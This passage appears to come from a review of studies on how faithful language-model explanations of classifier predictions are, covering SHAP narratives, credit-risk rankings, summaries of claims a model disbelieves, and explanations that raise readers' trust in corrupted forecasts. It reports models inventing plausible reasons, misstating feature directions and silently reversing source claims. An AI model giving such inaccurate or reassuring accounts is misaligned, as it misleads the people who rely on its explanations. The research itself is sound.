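| IMDB, logistic regression | 24,125 / 875 | 27.7% / 21.2% | 6.5 (5.1 to 7.9) | 13.0% / 19.8% | −6.9 (−8.1 to −5.6) |

Explanations of correct predictions mentioned more supporting terms and fewer contradicting ones than explanations of wrong predictions. This was true with both classifiers, but the size of the gap differed. On AG News, the difference in supporting terms was 12.9 points with the SVM and 6.2 with the logistic regression.

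The WikiOntology intervals are about five times as wide as those for AG News, which is surprising because WikiOntology should have nearly twice as many mismatches. If coverage varies about as much from text to text on both datasets, intervals that wide would imply only about 50 mismatches, so the calculation may have used a small part of the data.

Patil states that the measure shows agreement with an external baseline rather than faithfulness to DeepSeek-R1. The outside classifiers add up individual terms, while DeepSeek-R1 may have used the meaning of a whole sentence. An explanation could include all five supporting terms even if DeepSeek-R1 had not used them. An explanation that gave the model's real reason, such as the reviewer's regret at buying a ticket, could also score zero because it contained none of the listed words.

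Another problem is that the paper seems to define "supporting" terms in two ways. Its summary defines them relative to the predicted label, which seems to mean DeepSeek-R1's answer, but its detailed method uses the class predicted by the outside classifier. These definitions give opposite results when the two models disagree about a film review. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 misreads a positive review as negative because of the word "dull", while the outside classifier correctly predicts "positive". A faithful explanation would cite "dull", which would count as contradicting evidence under the second definition.

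One of Patil's tests suggests that Patil used the second definition. On AG News, DeepSeek-R1 classified 85.4% of articles correctly after Patil removed random terms and 87.7% after Patil removed contradicting terms. Compared with random removal, removing contradicting terms corrected 270 errors and introduced 98. If the terms had contradicted DeepSeek-R1's own answers, removing them should have reinforced its mistakes. The corrections make more sense if the terms contradicted the outside classifier's answers and that classifier was often right where DeepSeek-R1 was wrong.

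If so, some gap would appear even if every explanation were perfectly faithful. The measure would then give higher scores to explanations that argue for the correct answer, a flaw it would share with the early studies that compared explanations with human-written ones.

In the same test, removing the supporting terms left DeepSeek-R1's accuracy only 0.6 points lower than removing random ones did. This is weak evidence that its answers depended on those terms, although the remaining words may have carried the same meaning.

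Differences in how hard the texts are could also explain part of the gap. Articles that DeepSeek-R1 misclassifies are more likely to contain words that point to several classes, so explanations that quote them will tend to include more contradicting terms. Patil did not compare texts of similar difficulty or recheck the labels. One way to control for difficulty would be to compare right and wrong predictions on texts where the outside classifier was equally confident.

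### Plausible errors in SHAP narratives

The influence of an explainer's expectations is easier to see when the explainer has a record to report. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave five language models the three features with the largest SHAP values for each prediction. The language models explained 100 adverse decisions from each of four datasets, which covered loans, promotions, remedial classes at school and admission to law school.

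Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct direction of influence for 98.6% of features and GPT-4.1 for 94.4%. The two smallest models, Ministral 14B and GPT-4o mini, did so for 76.2% and 71.2%. In 86% of the errors, the text presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the adverse decision.

Some of these errors occurred because the model relied on prior assumptions instead of the record. In the promotion data, having one to five years of experience always lowered the predicted risk of leaving, which counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, with explanations that linked *greater* experience to stability and commitment. In the loan data, having no checking account was favourable, although it sounds unfavourable, and the same model never described it correctly.

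Other errors occurred when the record contained no reason for the adverse decision. For a third of the students, all three top features pointed towards passing. They were still required to take remedial classes because the threshold was only a 10% predicted risk of failing. A student whose record lowered the risk to 15% would still have to attend, and a faithful explanation would include this. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large instead described favourable features as risks, writing that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts, writing that employees with outside job offers had received few offers.

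Invented reasons of this kind may well be more common when a rejection is wrong, because someone who would have repaid a loan is likely to have a better record, with fewer real grounds for rejection. Van den Bulck and colleagues did not test this, but their datasets record what happened to each person, so they could do so without generating new explanations.

Their method of comparing social groups is also useful here. GPT-4o mini gave the correct direction for the most important feature in 34% of explanations for employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% for older employees. When the researchers changed only the stated age of the younger employees, the figure barely changed, from 34% to 32%, so the stated age did not cause the gap. The gap arose because younger employees were more likely to have one to five years of experience, the value that GPT-4o mini misread.

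An evaluator could also test the effect of correctness by giving the explainer the same record and prediction twice, once with a note that the applicant later repaid and once without it. If the note makes the explanation less accurate, the explainer is responding to the correct answer itself. If the note makes no difference, the gap more likely comes from something in the records of people the classifier misjudges.

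Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences in faithfulness between social groups, mainly because they made so few errors. They treated the groups differently in other ways. In 38% of its explanations of law-school rejections for non-white applicants, and 12% for white applicants, Claude stated that race and gender had played no part. These disclaimers took up some of the 250-word limit. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race and gender, but 28.0% when it didn't. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than about girls. A faithfulness score wouldn't measure either model's difference in treatment. With only 100 cases per dataset, the study could also have missed small differences in faithfulness.

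### Explaining a credit decision without the reasons

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested explainers with and without the record to see how much it helps. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, on 39,239 consumer loans with 24 features each. They then had three language models list the features that mattered most to individual predictions.

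When the prompt contained the correct ranking and told the models to copy it exactly, they did so almost perfectly. The only error in 3,000 outputs was a feature name with "months" instead of "years". Half of the cases were wrong predictions, so there was practically no gap between the groups. The models would presumably have copied a false ranking just as well, so the lack of a gap in this test shows only that copying is easy.

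The second test gave the models the applicant's details and the predicted probability of default, but not the ranking, and asked them to name the four most important features. The table shows the average share of the reference method's top four features that the models named.

| Explainer | Logistic regression | With two examples | XGBoost | With two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
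| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |
| Choosing at random | 16.7% | – | 16.7% | – |

Without examples, three of the six results are below chance. A model that merely lacked information should do about as well as random choice, so these models must have consistently favoured features that the reference method ranked low. This would happen if the models relied on expectations about lending that differed from how the classifier makes predictions.

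The poor result for the logistic regression may be partly due to the reference ranking. Geng and colleagues multiplied each feature's coefficient by the applicant's value. Unless they first subtracted the feature's average, a feature that is large for everyone, such as a credit score, could rank near the top even if it did little to distinguish applicants. An explainer that sensibly ranked such a feature lower would then look worse than it was.

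Two worked examples helped every model, and helped more with the logistic regression, whose reasons vary less between applicants. This suggests that explainers can learn some of a target's patterns from very little evidence. The results don't show whether the examples helped with wrong predictions, because the published averages combine right and wrong predictions.

Copying a list leaves no room for expectations, but the SHAP narratives required a model to look at an applicant's details and explain *why* each feature mattered. Plausible errors came in at that step, so small models got about a quarter of the directions wrong even though the prompt contained them, which seems to conflict with the copying test. Geng and colleagues suggest testing this directly by giving the explainer the applicant's details with a deliberately shuffled ranking. The evaluator would then check whether the explanation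 followed the ranking or what seemed plausible from the details.

### Reporting claims that a model disbelieves

Two studies outside the field of explanation come close to that test. Both gave language models a source that conflicted with the models' beliefs and measured how accurately the models reported the source's content. The model's belief serves as the reference answer, so a conflict between belief and source resembles a case where the explainer's blind answer differs from the prediction.

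In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except for the central claim, which was true in one and false in the other, so the false версions were neither longer nor more complicated than the true ones. For example, one document reported that the Earth orbits the Sun and the other that the Sun orbits the Earth. Each document presented its claim as the finding of a large study, and 22 versions of various language models had to summarise the document in one sentence.

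Every model was less faithful when reporting claims that opposed its beliefs. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was close to zero on political, moral and open scientific questions, where the models had no firm belief. This is good evidence that the models' beliefs caused the gap.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, found that making the input untrue had almost no effect on faithfulness. They gave nine open-weight models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked them to write the facts as sentences. Some lists were true, and in others the researchers replaced names, places or dates with invented ones (fictional data) or with real ones that made the facts false (counterfactual data). On a five-point scale of faithfulness, true data scored 4.49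 on average. Fictional data scored 0.030 lower and counterfactual data 0.049 lower.

An average can make a few serious failures look trivial. A penalty of 0.049 would mean that roughly an extra 1.2% of outputs failed if each failure lowered the score from 5 to 1, or an extra 4.9% if each lowered it by one point. Some failures were serious, as when Llama 4 Scout was given a false date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain and wrote the true date, 1620. Even so, the effect is close to the smallest gap in the other study and far below the largest.

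The choice of material probably explains much of the difference. Zahraei and colleagues included false medical advice and slurs against social groups, which models learn to avoid repeating. When they asked 19 open-weight versions a question about each document rather than for a summary, the average gap was 30.6 points on sensitive material and 9.5 on ordinary facts and mathematics. Their measure also counts a refusal as unfaithful. On sensitive opposing documents, Claude refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim 1.3% of the time, while one version of the open-weight model Tulu 3 silently reversed it 46.9% of the time. These should not count as the same failure, because a reader would notice a refusal but not a silent reversal.

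The models in the Czech and Slovak study may also have learned few facts that the counterfactual data could contradict. When Kochelka and colleagues asked them to classify each list as true, fictional or counterfactual, the smallest models were right 33% to 36% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. A lack of learned facts can't be the whole explanation, because the largest models were right about half the time and still scored only 0.02 points lower on counterfactual data.

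The result also depends on the judge. Those penalties come from scores given by the language model Kimi K3. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores for the same sentences gave a counterfactual penalty of 0.177, more than three times as large. Kimi's scores matched human scores much better, so its figure is more credible, but they were still too high by 0.35 points for sentences based on true data and by 0.16 for those based on counterfactual data, compared with human scores. That 0.19 difference is about four times Kimi's penalty, so the judge's bias might account for the entire penalty.

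Kochelka and colleagues also told the judges which lists were true, fictional or counterfactual. DeepSeek's scores rose by 0.15 points and agreed less with the human scores. It changed 23.5% of its scores, compared with 11.1% when it simply scored the sentences again. Kimi changed 11.1%, compared with 8.9% on a plain rerun. An evaluator of explanations can use the same comparison to test how telling a judge that a prediction was wrong affects its scores.

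Telling a model to stick to the source does not reliably make it more faithful. In the Czech and Slovak study, such an instruction made almost no difference. In the summary study, it raised faithfulness by 8.8 points for the typical model but lowered it for five of the fifteen models. Without the instruction, one of those five had often reported the false claim accurately and then added a separate note of disagreement, which the instruction forbade.

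These tasks are a reasonable guide to a separate explainer that receives SHAP values, because it too works from a record that may seem implausible. They suggest that such an explainer will usually report a surprising but harmless fact correctly, and that the risk of error is greater when the fact concerns something the model has learned to treat as sensitive, such as race or health. They are a much weaker guide to self-explanations, which have no such record behind them, so a model could summarise disagreeable documents perfectly and still misdescribe its own reasons.

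### When explanations reassure the reader

A gap matters most if explanations lead people to accept wrong predictions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model that forecasts a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of its forecasts from SHAP values and then acted as the readers, so the results are not direct evidence about people.

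In one experiment, the researchers corrupted the record of recent consumption for each of 60 weeks, making it unusually low in cold seasons and high in warm ones. The forecasts were therefore based on false data, and the readers had to say whether each one was reliable.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal forecasts that readers called reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Corrupted forecasts that readers called unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

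With explanations, the readers caught half as many bad forecasts, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate a reader's ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to give one answer. On these figures, the readers' ability score is about 1.1 both with and without explanations. The explanations therefore seem to have made readers more willing to accept any forecast, without changing how well they could tell good forecasts from bad. The practical result is still worse if nobody else checks the forecasts, because more bad ones are accepted.

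Even faithful explanations could have this effect. Lukassen and colleagues describe the explanations as accurate accounts of the SHAP values for the corrupted data. If recent consumption was implausibly low for January, an explanation could correctly attribute a lower forecast to low consumption without any mention that the figure looked wrong. The researchers suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs, preferably before the explanation.

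Another experiment tested whether the content of an explanation mattered. Readers estimated the size of the forecast's error and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the matching one, and 3.90 with one written for a different week. Accuracy, in the same order, was 45.0%, 47.9% and 45.8%, with no significant differences. The mismatched explanations raised confidence almost as much as the matching ones, though their effect fell just short of statistical significance.

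Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, including predicting how the forecast would change after an edit to the data. The intervals were wide enough to allow for a modest benefit. All the results come from 60 weeks in one household, and people might react more or less strongly than language models do.

A test with loan officers could use the same design, but it would have to report results for right and wrong predictions separately. Suppose the officers reviewed 900 right predictions and 100 wrong ones, and explanations affected them as they affected the language models. Explanations would raise the share of predictions the officers judged correctly from 88.5% to 90.0%, but they would also raise the number of wrong predictions the officers accepted from 70 to 85.
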